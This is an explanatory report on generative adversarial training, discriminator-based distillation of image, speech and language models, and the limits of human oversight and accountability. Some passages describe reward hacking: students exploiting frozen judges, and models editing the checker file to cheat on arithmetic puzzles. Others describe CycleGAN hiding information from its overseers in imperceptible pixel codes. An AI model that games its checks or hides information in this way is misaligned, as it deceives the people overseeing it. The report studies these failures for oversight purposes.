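# Human oversight and accountability for the outputs of adversarially trained generative models

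## What is an adversarially trained generative model, and where do people take part in making one?

An adversarially trained generative model is a neural network that learned to produce images, sound, text or other data by training against a second neural network. The producing network is the generator. The other network, the discriminator, receives real examples mixed with the generator's outputs and returns a score for each one, an estimate of how likely it is to be real. The generator's weights then change in whatever direction would have raised the scores of its outputs. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the original form, the generative adversarial network or GAN. (Adversarial training is also the name of an unrelated practice, in which developers harden a model by training it on hostile inputs. That practice is not the subject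 here.)

Other methods, especially diffusion, have displaced GANs in much of image generation, but research on GANs continues. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) presents a simplified GAN that compared well with diffusion models on several standard image datasets.

An adversarially trained generative model can be trained without anyone looking at its outputs. How this affects people's understanding of the model, their control over it and their responsibility for its outputs depends on how the training works and where people take part before and after it.

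### One round of training

A generator starts from a latent code, usually a list of random numbers. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, described StyleGAN, a face generator from the chip company NVIDIA, whose latent codes have 512 entries and whose pictures measure 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Before training, every code comes out as meaningless noise. One round then goes like this:

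1. Draw a batch of latent codes at random and run each through the generator.
2. Draw a batch of the same size from the real examples.
3. Run both batches through the discriminator, which returns a number between 0 and 1 for each item.
4. Adjust the discriminator's weights so that the real items would score slightly higher and the generated ones slightly lower.
5. Draw fresh latent codes, generate again and score the results. Holding the discriminator fixed, adjust the generator's weights so that these outputs would score slightly higher.

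Developers vary how often they update each network. Goodfellow and colleagues updated each network once per round, the option that required the least computation. In *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) trained a much larger model, BigGAN, and updated the discriminator twice for every generator update.

In step 5 the software calculates whether making each pixel slightly lighter or darker would have raised the score, and traces that back to the generator's weights. The generator never receives a real photograph. It learns about the data only through the discriminator, which is why Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, compared the discriminator more to a teacher than to an adversary.

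As a formula, the 2014 objective is:

min over G, max over D, of V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

In this formula, x is a real example, z is a latent code, G(z) is the generator's output and D is the discriminator's score. E is an average, taken over the real data in the first term and over random latent codes in the second. V is high when real examples score near 1 and outputs score near 0, so the discriminator is updated to raise V and the generator to lower it. The primer *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) describes the discriminator as learning to compare the distributions of real and generated data, while the generator gradually removes the difference by changing its own distribution.

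Even the first GANs did not follow the formula exactly. Early in training, the discriminator confidently rejects nearly everything the generator produces, so the second term becomes nearly flat and gives the generator almost no indication of how to improve. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested that the generator maximise log D(G(z)) instead, which has the same balance point but gives a stronger push at the start.

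Now suppose that the generator stops changing and the discriminator trains to perfection. Take one possible item x. Let a be how common x is in the real data and b how common it is among the generator's outputs. If y is the score, the item contributes a·log y + b·log(1 − y) to V. Setting the derivative, a/y − b/(1 − y), to zero gives y = a/(a + b). In the usual notation:

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

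For example, half the real pictures might show cats and half dogs, while the generator makes 90% cats and 10% dogs. The best discriminator scores a cat at 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or 0.36, and a dog at 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 0.83. Because a generated dog scores more than twice as high as a generated cat, the updates shift the generator's weights until some latent codes that used to produce cats produce dogs instead.

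| Generator's share of cats | Best score for a cat | Best score for a dog | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.36 | 0.83 | −1.18 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.63 | −1.34 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.39 |

The last row is the end point, where the generator's distribution equals the data's and every score is 0.5. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that V, with the best discriminator in place, reaches its minimum of −log 4 (about −1.39) only at this point. Nobody had to label the pictures or notice that dogs were scarce.

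All this assumes a perfect discriminator and a generator whose distribution can change freely. Real training adjusts millions of weights in small steps, and Goodfellow notes that the convergence proof does not carry over to that case. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise explains that a theorem about the ideal objective does not show that alternating updates are stable. In practice, these updates are often unstable. BigGAN's training collapsed at large scale, and a GAN can also suffer mode collapse, producing only part of the variety in its data.

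### What the score leaves out

The best score for an item depends only on how common the item is in the data and among the outputs. The cat picture that scored 0.36 may be flawless, but it scored badly because the generator makes too many like it.

Karras and colleagues collected 70,000 portraits for StyleGAN from the photo site Flickr and kept only those under permissive licences. A licence comes from whoever holds the rights to a photograph, often the photographer, so the person in the picture may not have consented to it or even know about it. The discriminator would have worked the same way if the researchers had ignored licences.

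Similarly, the scores don't show whether a generator is fair. Karras and colleagues acknowledge that their collection inherits the biases of Flickr, and a generator that matched it perfectly would reproduce them with every score at 0.5. The push towards dogs corrects an imbalance only because the data were balanced. If the data were 90% cats and the generator made equal numbers of cats and dogs, cats would score 0.64 and dogs 0.17, and the same procedure would push the generator towards cats.

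The training score also does not measure whether an output is true. A generated portrait may show no real person, yet an ideal generator's portraits score the same as photographs. The goal, which researchers call distribution matching, is for the outputs as a whole to resemble the training collection, so no single output has to be correct. The score does not measure harm either, so a picture that would humiliate its subject scores well if the collection holds many similar pictures and the generator makes few.

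*Automating Generative Deep Learning for Artistic Purposes* (Berns, Broad and colleagues, 2021) mentions developers who reuse the discriminator to filter finished outputs. In principle, this works only to the extent that training fell short of its goal. If the generator matched the data perfectly, the discriminator would return 0.5 for every output and could not separate one from another. The filter removes outputs that look unlike the data, whether or not they are false or harmful.

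### Where people decide

Berns and colleagues broke down the process of making a generative model into steps to see how much of it software could take over, and found that people make choices at nearly every step. One of the six choices that matter most here is which checkpoint to use, a checkpoint being a version of the model saved at one point in its training.

| Decision | What people normally look at | Do they see individual outputs? |
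|---|---|---|
| Choosing the data | Real examples, or rules for collecting them | No |
| Setting the objective | Loss functions, penalties, results of trial runs | A few samples at most |
| Choosing a checkpoint | Automatic quality scores, sometimes a sheet of samples | A small sample |
| Releasing the model | Scores and samples from the chosen checkpoint | A small sample |
| Selecting outputs | The outputs, where anyone selects at all | Yes, if a person does it |
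| Publishing outputs | The output, or only the system that posts it | Yes by hand, no if automated |

People do much of their close checking on the training data. After automatic filters had pruned the Flickr portraits, Karras and colleagues used workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to remove statues, paintings and photographs of photographs. These workers judged individual photographs, not images from the generator. The artist Eryk Salvaggio, in *What was the GAN?*, recalls that commercial projects often paid people a few pennies per image for cropping and checking. Artists did this work themselves. Anna Ridler, for instance, took thousands of photographs of tulips and kept checking what the set still lacked. Salvaggio thinks this gave artists "more complete control in the places that mattered most", since a GAN could only extend what was in its training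 images. That seems right for a small personal collection, but much less so for 70,000 portraits of strangers.

People set the objective mostly by reading automatic scores of how closely a model's outputs, taken as a whole, resemble the data. Brock and colleagues found that one penalty, at its default strength, made BigGAN's training stable but cut an automatic quality score by 45%. They preferred the unstable version, stopped training early and reported scores from checkpoints saved just before the collapse. Karras and colleagues reported the best automatic score from any point in training. They also roughly doubled the training, from 12 million to 25 million images, because the score kept improving, although their own measurements suggested that the model's internal representation was growing more tangled.

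Someone usually looks at samples before choosing a checkpoint. Berns and colleagues point out that adversarial training has no obvious stopping point, so developers often run it for a fixed period and then inspect the results by eye. They inspect far fewer images than the discriminator has processed. StyleGAN's discriminator received 25 million real images and presumably about as many generated ones. A person viewing one image per second for eight hours every day would need more than two years to see all the generated ones.

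After a model is released, its makers may no longer see what it produces. The StyleGAN and BigGAN teams both published their trained networks, which let anyone with the files generate pictures without the makers seeing them.

Brock and colleagues showed that discarding extreme values in the latent code improves individual images but reduces variety, a technique they named the truncation trick. Users choose how strongly to apply it. Karras and colleagues used a version of it for the sample images they describe as "uncurated", so somebody had chosen the setting even though nobody had picked the images individually. By contrast, Goodfellow and colleagues described their 2014 samples as fair random draws, "not cherry-picked".

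Whether people select among the outputs depends on the use. According to Berns and colleagues, developers in most standard applications sample at random and don't filter the results, and those who do filter often use another model to do it. Generated data can also go straight into another system's training set, in medicine for example, without anyone having to look at the records. Artists, by contrast, spend much of their time picking a few results from a great many. *Human in the Loop for Machine Creativity* (2021) treats this curation as probably no less important than the quality of the model, and adds that curators may be unable to explain their choices.

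Ordinary users of face generators probably choose among the outputs too. For the study *Detecting CNN-Generated Facial Images in Real-World Scenarios* (2020), researchers picked 1,000 good StyleGAN faces by hand and left out those with obvious blobs because they assumed real users would discard them. They did not measure whether users do this, but the assumption is plausible. If it is correct, the pictures in circulation look better than the generator's average, and the people who chose them were looking for visible flaws.

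### What "little human involvement" means

Adversarial training can involve substantial human work, perhaps more than some training on human ratings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) taught software agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots by asking people which of two short clips of behaviour they preferred. A network fitted to those answers scored the rest. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and about an hour of human time was enough to train some complex new behaviours. Checking the 70,000 portraits used to train StyleGAN at one second each would take more than nineteen hours, so StyleGAN may well have needed more hours of human judgement.

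The raters in Christiano's experiment judged the system's own behaviour, and their answers shaped its later updates, whereas StyleGAN's workers judged photographs. For these models, then, the phrase means only that no human judgement of the generator's outputs is used to update its weights.

*HumanGAN* (Fujii, Saito and colleagues, 2019) replaced the discriminator network with people and trained a speech generator on their perception of how natural the results sounded. Listeners accept some processed voices as human even though no person ever produced them, so the range of acceptable speech is wider than the range of real recordings. The HumanGAN generator could represent that wider range, which a basic GAN cannot. Resemblance to the data and acceptability to people are therefore different standards. Neither tests for truth or consent, which human judges assess only if someone asks them to.

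### Oversight and accountability

Human oversight here means a person's ability to understand, check, correct or stop a system or its outputs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when they see a risk. The paper separates real-time oversight, where someone can halt or change a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, where someone watches results in bulk and retrains or redesigns the system. Choosing a checkpoint can be part of systemic oversight. Real-time oversight of a GAN's outputs begins only when a person looks at them one by one. A person may do this when selecting or publishing the outputs, or may not do it at all.

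*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes four conditions for either kind of oversight to be effective: the overseer has an action available that would avert the harm, knows when to take it and which action to take, is able to carry it out, and wants to. Adversarial training leaves the first condition largely intact, since a developer can stop a run or delete a checkpoint at any moment. The second is harder to meet because the metrics a developer sees measure how closely outputs resemble the training data, so a run that is going wrong in some other respect can appear normal.

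Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation must explain an output and bear the consequences. This definition comes from Bovens's 2007 article on European government, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, which describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Accountability applies after the fact, whereas oversight can prevent harm. Bovens also insists that transparency is not enough. Publishing BigGAN's weights let anyone examine the model, but did not by itself entitle anyone to demand an explanation.

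Oversight and accountability can each exist without the other. Suppose a company fills an advertising site overnight with ten thousand portraits straight from a generator, and nobody looks at any of them. One closely resembles a real woman, who sues under a law that makes the company pay for such harm whether or not it was careless. The company is accountable because it has to answer to a court and bear the cost, but nobody oversaw the outputs. *Accountability in artificial intelligence* (Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, 2023) cites strict liability, the legal name for such a rule, as a case where one can be accountable without being morally responsible. Now suppose the site belongs to an anonymous hobbyist, who inspects every portrait and deletes any that resembles a known person. This is oversight, and perhaps good oversight, but there is no accountability because nobody can identify the hobbyist,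 so no court can demand an explanation and the hobbyist faces no consequences for a careless approval.

The company might respond to its lawsuit by appointing a moderator and allowing four hours to review the next ten thousand portraits, or about a second and a half each. If it then blames the moderator for anything they miss, it creates what Gaube and colleagues call the illusion of human control, where a person is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the means to do it.

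## Where is adversarial training used today, and what does the automatic judge get wrong?

Much of the adversarial training that developers described in 2025 and 2026 starts with a working diffusion or language model. Developers add a discriminator near the end of training to make the generator faster, smaller or sharper. The discriminator's output is used alongside other training signals, and the examples it is trained to classify as genuine often come from another model.

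### Fast image and video generators

A diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise from random static over many steps. The open image model SD3.5 Large takes 28 steps by default, and each step means running a very large network. To save time, developers use distillation, in which they train a copy of the model (the student) to reach a similar picture to the original (the teacher) in one to four steps. *Stable Audio 3* (2026), which applies the idea to audio, explains that a student trained only to minimise its squared error against the teacher tends to smooth away fine detail, and that a discriminator helps because it penalises the missing detail.

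Adversarial training produced SD3.5 Turbo, the fast version of SD3.5 Large, and FLUX Schnell, another popular image model. Ziv and Sharif (2026) point out in *Haste Makes Waste?* that FLUX Schnell's developer has disclosed neither the teacher nor the full recipe. Second-hand descriptions can omit even more. *Stabilizing, Scaling & Enhancing MeanFlow for Large-scale Diffusion Distillation* (2026) lists FLUX Schnell as a product of "latent diffusion distillation", so someone who read only that comparison would not learn that its training used a discriminator.

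Video generation has also moved from early GANs that produced whole clips by themselves to methods that use a discriminator to refine a diffusion model, as *One-Forcing* (2026) describes. *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025) gives a typical sequence: distillation cut the work from 100 network evaluations per video to 16, picture quality dropped, and adversarial training then repaired it. But the discriminator isn't essential. *Avatar V* (2026), which presents a model that animates a person's likeness, calls its adversarial loss optional, and *Video DeltaNet* (2026) describes a fast video model distilled with an established method without its GAN term. *Parallel Decoding Distillation for Fast Image and Video Generation* (2026) gives one reason to leave it out, reporting that adversarial losses and a related technique cause mode collapse, with less varied videos and too little motion.

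In many of these systems the discriminator no longer compares outputs with photographs or filmed scenes. *Adversarial Distribution Matching for Diffusion Distillation Towards Efficient Image and Video Synthesis* (2025) first trains the student against pictures made by the teacher, and builds one of its two discriminators from the teacher's network. *Neodragon* (2025), on video generation for phones, tested a discriminator that trains only a small network on top of the teacher's frozen one. Such a discriminator can hardly penalise flaws that the teacher's network does not detect.

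Human judgement can also enter through the discriminator. *Seedance 1.0* (2025) describes a video model whose discriminator learned partly from human preference data and steers the student model towards outputs that people favour. Human preferences therefore influence that generator's weights, unlike StyleGAN's. More commonly, an automatic score determines which version of a model is kept. *ROAD* (2026), which makes one-step image generators, evaluated its models every 500 steps and kept the checkpoint with the best automatic quality score.

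A model distilled to generate images faster may produce more nudity than the original. Ziv and Sharif gave 1,000 prompts from a collection of sexually explicit requests to SD3.5 Large and to SD3.5 Turbo, the faster model distilled from it with a discriminator. A nudity detector flagged 24.3% of Large's images and 32.3% of Turbo's. The rate rose almost as much, from 25.6% to 32.8%, when Ziv and Sharif distilled another model, FLUX Dev, without a discriminator. Using fewer steps usually raised the rates in the slower models too, so the reduction in steps is a more likely cause than the discriminator. A method for removing unwanted concepts was also less effective on the distilled models. It lowered the rate to 8.2% in SD3.5 Large but only to 15.0% in Turbo, and the gap was smaller between FLUX Dev and its distilled version.

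### Speech and upscaling

GANs remain common in vocoders, the components that turn a compact description of speech into a waveform. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseGAN*, built a vocoder with about 500,000 parameters, small enough to run in real time on a portable device. Its GAN reconstructs only the phase of the sound waves, while a different method reconstructs their amplitude.

*Voxtral TTS* (2026) describes a speech generator from the French company Mistral in which adversarial training plays only a small part. A codec compresses a recording into a short sequence of codes and turns codes back into sound. Developers trained the codec to reduce the difference between a set of discriminators' internal activations for the original recording and for its reconstruction, rather than using the discriminators' verdicts directly. Each reconstruction therefore had a specific recording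 to match, unlike the faces StyleGAN generates. The developers trained the language model, which predicts the codes and therefore much of how a sentence sounds, without a discriminator.

Image upscaling uses similar mixtures. In *The First Challenge on Mobile Real-World Image Super-Resolution at NTIRE 2026* (2026), a report on a competition, one team's training objective has eight weighted terms. The adversarial term has a weight of 0.5, against 3 for each of two measures of visual similarity. (The weights are only a rough guide to influence because the terms run on different scales.)

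In pure GANs, such as StyleGAN, BigGAN and the simplified GAN of 2025, the discriminator supplies essentially the whole training signal. Findings about them may not hold for Voxtral or SD3.5 Turbo, where a discriminator shaped only one component or one late stage of training.

### Language models that imitate another model

The original GAN method is hard to apply to text because it depends on tiny changes to an output, and a word cannot be changed slightly. Developers therefore treat the discriminator's score as a reward and use reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded answers more likely. Zheng, Liu and colleagues used such a reward to make a diffusion language model up to 64 times faster (*Ultra-Fast Language Generation via Discrete Diffusion Divergence Instruct*, 2025).

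The fullest test on chatbots comes from Microsoft Research. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained small open models to imitate GPT-5-Chat, a proprietary OpenAI model that returns text but not the probabilities behind it. They collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to about 200,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. The students were five models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each discriminator began as a copy of its student, with an added output that gives an answer a single score.

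Training began with one pass through the data in which the student simply imitated the teacher's answers and the discriminator practised telling them apart. Two adversarial passes followed. For each prompt the student wrote eight answers, and those that scored above the group's average became more likely. The discriminator meanwhile learned to minimise

−log σ(D(teacher's answer) − D(student's answer))

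where D is the score and σ converts the difference into a probability. If the teacher's answer leads by 2 points, the loss is 0.13; if they tie, it is 0.69. By this arithmetic the discriminator scored some 3.2 million answers from each student, and no person had to read any of them.

To evaluate the results, another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, wrote reference answers and graded the students against them. A score of 50 means parity with the reference. On 500 held-out prompts from the same source, the teacher scored 51.7 and the students scored as follows:

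| Student | Before | After plain imitation | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

Human raters compared three of the student models with their earlier versions and with versions trained only by imitation. In almost every comparison, the raters preferred the adversarially trained model on more than half of the prompts and rated it worse on fewer than 30%.

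The gains look real, but the scores span a narrow range. The largest student was only 1.7 points behind the teacher before any training. Longer answers may also have helped the adversarially trained students, since GPT-4o was instructed to consider level of detail when grading. Those students averaged 372 to 439 tokens (word fragments) per answer on this test, compared with 329 for the teacher.

### Why a frozen judge fails

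Chi and colleagues also tried the more usual arrangement, in which the judge stops learning before the student starts to train against it. They gave a student the initial round of imitation, trained a discriminator on its answers, and froze that discriminator. After about 300 steps the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's. This is reward hacking: the score goes up while the thing it was meant to measure gets worse. With a discriminator that kept learning, Chi and colleagues saw no sign of it over what they describe as thousands of steps. (A full run, including the initial imitation, took about 2,400.)

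A later paper from Meta helps to explain the difference. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, proved that the best possible discriminator of this type gives an answer the score

log(how likely the teacher is to write it / how likely the student is to write it)

plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The student in this formula is whichever version supplied the discriminator's training examples.

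Suppose that 10% of the teacher's answers are long, but only 5% of the student's. A discriminator trained at this point gives long answers a higher score, quite rightly. Now let the student write more of them:

| Student's share of long answers | Frozen judge: long / short | Updated judge: long / short |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.69 / −0.05 | 0.69 / −0.05 |
| 10% | 0.69 / −0.05 | 0 / 0 |
| 50% | 0.69 / −0.05 | −1.61 / 0.59 |

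The frozen judge still rewards length after the student has caught up with the teacher, so the student gains by making every answer long. The updated judge stops rewarding length at 10% and penalizes it beyond that. Even a perfect judge can be exploited once frozen, because its scores are correct only for the version of the student it was trained on. Real judges are also imperfect. The frozen judge was presumably trained on few answers near 1,300 tokens, so its high scores for them were extrapolation, and nothing in the training could correct them.

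When the automatic judge, or discriminator, is trained alongside the generator, it must be neither too weak nor too strong. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a discriminator updated only once per step falls behind and gives noisy rewards that are open to hacking. In *Live Music Diffusion Models* (2026), a weak discriminator quickly destabilised the training of a music generator until the discriminator received extra training on longer recordings. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) guards against the opposite problem, a discriminator too far ahead to give useful guidance, by freezing it whenever the generator's recent rewards fall below a threshold.

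A judge that is updated during training can also lose its ability to detect earlier failures. Ma and colleagues give the example of a student that moves from invented answers to unhelpful refusals. Because the discriminator trains only on the latest answers, it no longer gets examples of the invented ones and may not penalise them if they return. To counter this, they store 4,096 recent comparisons and draw half of each discriminator batch from them. In 748 adversarial updates of one run, the ordinary discriminator fell below chance six times, meaning it scored the student's fresh answers above the teacher's more often than not. With the store, this happened once. The resulting students scored 1.0 to 2.0 points higher on average, according to three different grading models. The store covers only about 16 steps, so it guards against recent failures but not those from early in the run.

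The same experiments make the original gains look less certain. Ma and colleagues repeated the ordinary adversarial method on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, which gained 0.5, 0.6 or 3.4 points on the main chat test, depending on the grading model. The Microsoft paper reported a gain of 2.1 points. With one of the three grading models, plain imitation scored slightly higher than the adversarial method on two of the four test sets.

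### What the judge measures

The formula above includes only the student's resemblance to the teacher, so stability means that the student keeps resembling the teacher. If GPT-5-Chat confidently repeats a common medical error in 30% of its answers to some question, the ideal discriminator pushes the student towards repeating it 30% of the time. A student that stopped making the error would score worse. Neither team tested for such inherited errors, and GPT-4o's grade combines accuracy with helpfulness, relevance and level of detail.

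A student that earns similar grades to its teacher can still be easy to tell apart from it. In Ma and colleagues' run of the ordinary method, the discriminator still picked out the teacher's answer 89% of the time on average. Length is one visible difference. On one of the other test sets, the 14-billion-parameter student averaged 263 tokens against the teacher's 149, while a student trained by plain imitation averaged 151. Chi and colleagues set a length limit that the discriminator had not enforced. They chose the checkpoint with the highest GPT-4o score among those whose answers had an acceptable length, but did not say what length they accepted.

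In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to repair faulty programs, using human-written repairs as examples. When they trained it only on the discriminator's score, which measured resemblance to the human repairs, the model learned to make small edits as people do but repaired no more programs than before. When they multiplied that score by the result of an automatic correctness test, so that failed repairs scored zero, accuracy rose from 50% to 65% and the edits stayed small.

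The discriminator may also rely on trivial features. In a story-writing experiment, a discriminator that read complete stories relied heavily on their length, and the length of the model's stories swung back and forth during training. Damani and colleagues got steadier results by giving the discriminator short summaries of plot, style and tone instead. They chose those features themselves, so this step lets people influence what the discriminator judges.

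The technique worked best in the third experiment, where the model had to solve arithmetic puzzles but could cheat by editing the file that checked its answers. Models trained on the check alone, even with a penalty for drifting from their starting point, cheated more than 96% of the time. With a discriminator, cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell to about 1%, probably because cheating had become a reliable sign that an answer came from the model. This worked because 90% of the example solutions were honest. If most of them had involved cheating, the discriminator would presumably have favoured it.

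### A standard that keeps moving

Overseers therefore face a trade-off between a judge that is easy to inspect and one that is harder to exploit. Before training starts, a developer can feed a frozen judge 1,300-token answers, invented facts or insults and see how it scores them, and an auditor can repeat the test a year later. But a student can exploit a frozen judge within a few hundred steps. A judge that keeps learning, like the discriminator that changed 748 times in Ma and colleagues' runs, is harder to exploit because it keeps changing, but this also means that no single version of it is the standard the student trained against.

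The final discriminator is a poor substitute for the earlier versions. Suppose an auditor wants to know why a student learned to give vague answers about drug doses. The discriminator may have rewarded vagueness at step 200 but stopped by step 700, once the student had become vaguer than the teacher. The final discriminator would then score vague answers low. Ma and colleagues also had the final discriminators from their two methods rank the same sets of answers. The rankings agreed well but not fully, with an average correlation of 0.80, although both discriminators had started from the same checkpoint and the same teacher answers.

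Part of the standard stays fixed. An auditor can read the teacher's answers, which are public in this case, and rerun a correctness test like the one Damani and colleagues used. These show what the student was supposed to resemble, but not which differences the discriminator penalised at a given point in training. To find that out, the auditor needs discriminator checkpoints from throughout the run, which developers have little reason to keep once the student is finished.

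## What can a generator learn without its makers noticing?

Even a complete set of discriminator checkpoints would show an auditor only what training rewarded, and a generator can obtain that reward in ways its developers did not foresee. Experiments from 2017 and 2018 show this with CycleGAN, a method for converting one kind of image into another. Its objective fits on a few lines and its code is public, yet researchers other than its developers had to discover how the networks were meeting that objective.

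### Translating images without matched pairs

Developers would ideally train a generator to turn aerial photographs into street maps using matched pairs, each a photograph and a map of the same place. For many tasks, no such pairs exist. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Monet's riverbank scenes, which nobody photographed in colour from where he painted them. The paper introduced CycleGAN, which needs only two separate collections, such as one of paintings and one of photographs.

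A discriminator alone cannot ensure that a generator turns each photograph into the right map. If it checks only that the outputs look like maps, the generator could turn a photograph of a harbour into a flawless map of some suburb. Infinitely many ways of assigning maps to photographs would give the same overall distribution of maps, and the discriminator cannot distinguish the right one from the others.

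CycleGAN therefore trains four networks at once. Generator F turns photographs into maps, and generator G turns maps into photographs. One discriminator judges the maps and the other judges the photographs. An extra term, the cycle-consistency loss, rewards the generators for getting back to the original image. For a photograph x and a map y, it is

average of |G(F(x)) − x| + average of |F(G(y)) − y|

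where the bars mean the pixel-by-pixel difference. Zhu and colleagues compare this to translating a sentence from English into French and back, which ought to return the same sentence. They gave the cycle loss ten times the weight of the adversarial losses.

People shown a real image and one generated by CycleGAN picked the generated one as real in about a quarter of trials, for both maps and aerial photographs. None of four earlier methods fooled them in more than 3% of trials. Zhu and colleagues also noticed that translating an image into the other type and back often returned something very close to the original, even with aerial photographs and maps, where the photograph holds far more detail. They reported this in two sentences and did not explain it.

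### A photograph stored in a map

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, looked into where the extra detail came from. (Steganography is hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one.) They trained a CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps, then gave it photographs it had not trained on. One showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The generated map was plain grey in that spot, but the dots reappeared in the photograph that G rebuilt from the map. The same thing happened with nearly every photograph, and with other datasets.

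When they exaggerated the map's contrast, they found a fine pattern in the grey area. To test how much G depended on it, they added random noise to generated maps, converted the maps back to photographs and measured the average change over 50 photographs. The damage was close to its maximum once the noise reached about 3 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, a change too small to see. Noise that varied smoothly across the map did little harm. So most of the information about the photograph was in faint pixel-to-pixel variation rather than in the roads and parks that a person would read. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards fine variation to shrink files, destroyed the reconstruction.

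The objective rewarded this because it required G to reconstruct details of the photograph that an ordinary map does not contain. Many different photographs fit the same map, since a map does not record the colour of a roof or the position of each tree. Suppose a grey patch stands for a dark roof (brightness 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1) in half the photographs and a pale roof (0.8) in the other half. If the map gives no clue, G has to produce the same roof every time. A roof of 0.5 is wrong by 0.3 every time, and no other single shade has a lower average error. If F makes the patch one level in 256 lighter whenever the roof is pale, G can learn to use that difference to produce the right roof, and the error drops to zero. The cycle loss falls a great deal, while the discriminator rates the map almost exactly as realistic as before.

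"Hiding" is only shorthand, because training strengthened whatever lowered the loss, and a faint code lowered it. Both generators adapted to the code. Chu and colleagues found that as training went on, smaller and smaller changes to a map were enough to make G produce a chosen photograph.

The code is also hard to read, even for someone who knows the map contains one. Chu and colleagues pasted a tree onto a grass field in two places and recorded how the generated map changed each time. When they applied both changes to the original map, the resulting photograph contained both trees. But each change spread far beyond the tree's location, and applying one to a different map did not reliably produce a tree, so neither change could serve as a general pattern for "tree".

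Chu and colleagues made imperceptible changes to a map that caused G to produce almost any aerial photograph they chose, and an attacker could do the same. There may also be a confidentiality problem, which they did not raise. If an agency kept its photographs secret and released only the maps generated from them, anyone who had G could recover much of the photographs, unless the map files had been compressed.

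*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 surprises from machine learning and includes this case as an example of reward hacking. It recommends that developers distrust a newly designed objective even after extensive testing. That seems right, although in this case a developer might have spotted the problem in advance by asking whether a map could contain what the loss required.

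### Tumours added and removed

In the map experiment, the visible picture was roughly what the developers wanted. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) showed in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* that the visible content can also be wrong. They translated brain scans from one type of MRI, FLAIR, to another, T1. The two types use different scanner settings and highlight different tissue, so a reliable translator might save a patient time in the scanner.

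They began with 1,700 image slices, half with tumours and half without, and set aside 300 for testing. From the other 1,400 they built eleven training sets, in which the share of T1 scans with tumours ranged from 0% to 100%. They trained three models on each set, each with a different loss, for a total of 33. A separate neural network then classified the translated test scans as healthy or not.

| Loss | Training data | What it rewards | Result |
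|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | Unpaired. Half the FLAIR scans always had tumours; the T1 share varied | Realistic T1 scans, and recovery of the original | Tumour diagnoses rose with the T1 share |
| Conditional GAN | Matched pairs, so the share varied in both types | An input and output that look like a genuine pair | Steadier diagnoses, but pixel errors still varied with the share |
| Pixel loss (L1) | Matched pairs, so the share varied in both types | A small error at each pixel | Least bias, but it failed on tumours when training included none |

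CycleGAN removed tumours from scans of sick patients when the target data contained no tumours, and added them to healthy brains when the target data contained only scans with tumours. These are hallucinated features, realistic details with no basis in the input or in the patient. Even where the classifier gave the right answer for all 33 versions of a scan, the tumour could shrink at one end of the range and grow at the other. A yes-or-no label would not show this change in size, which matters to a doctor.

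The formula for the ideal discriminator explains the direction of the errors. Suppose that 80% of the target scans show tumours but only 50% of the source scans do. A faithful translator would produce tumours in half of its outputs. The discriminator would score an output with a tumour at 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or 0.62, and a healthy one at 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or 0.29. Training would push the generator towards tumours until 80% of its outputs had them, which means adding tumours to the scans of 30 of every 50 healthy patients.

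The cycle loss should discourage this, because a scan that gains a tumour in translation should still have one when translated back, and so differ from the original. But as Cohen and colleagues point out, citing the map experiment, the translated image can carry the information needed to rebuild the original. A faint code for "this brain was healthy" would let the second generator remove the tumour. They did not check their own models for such a code.

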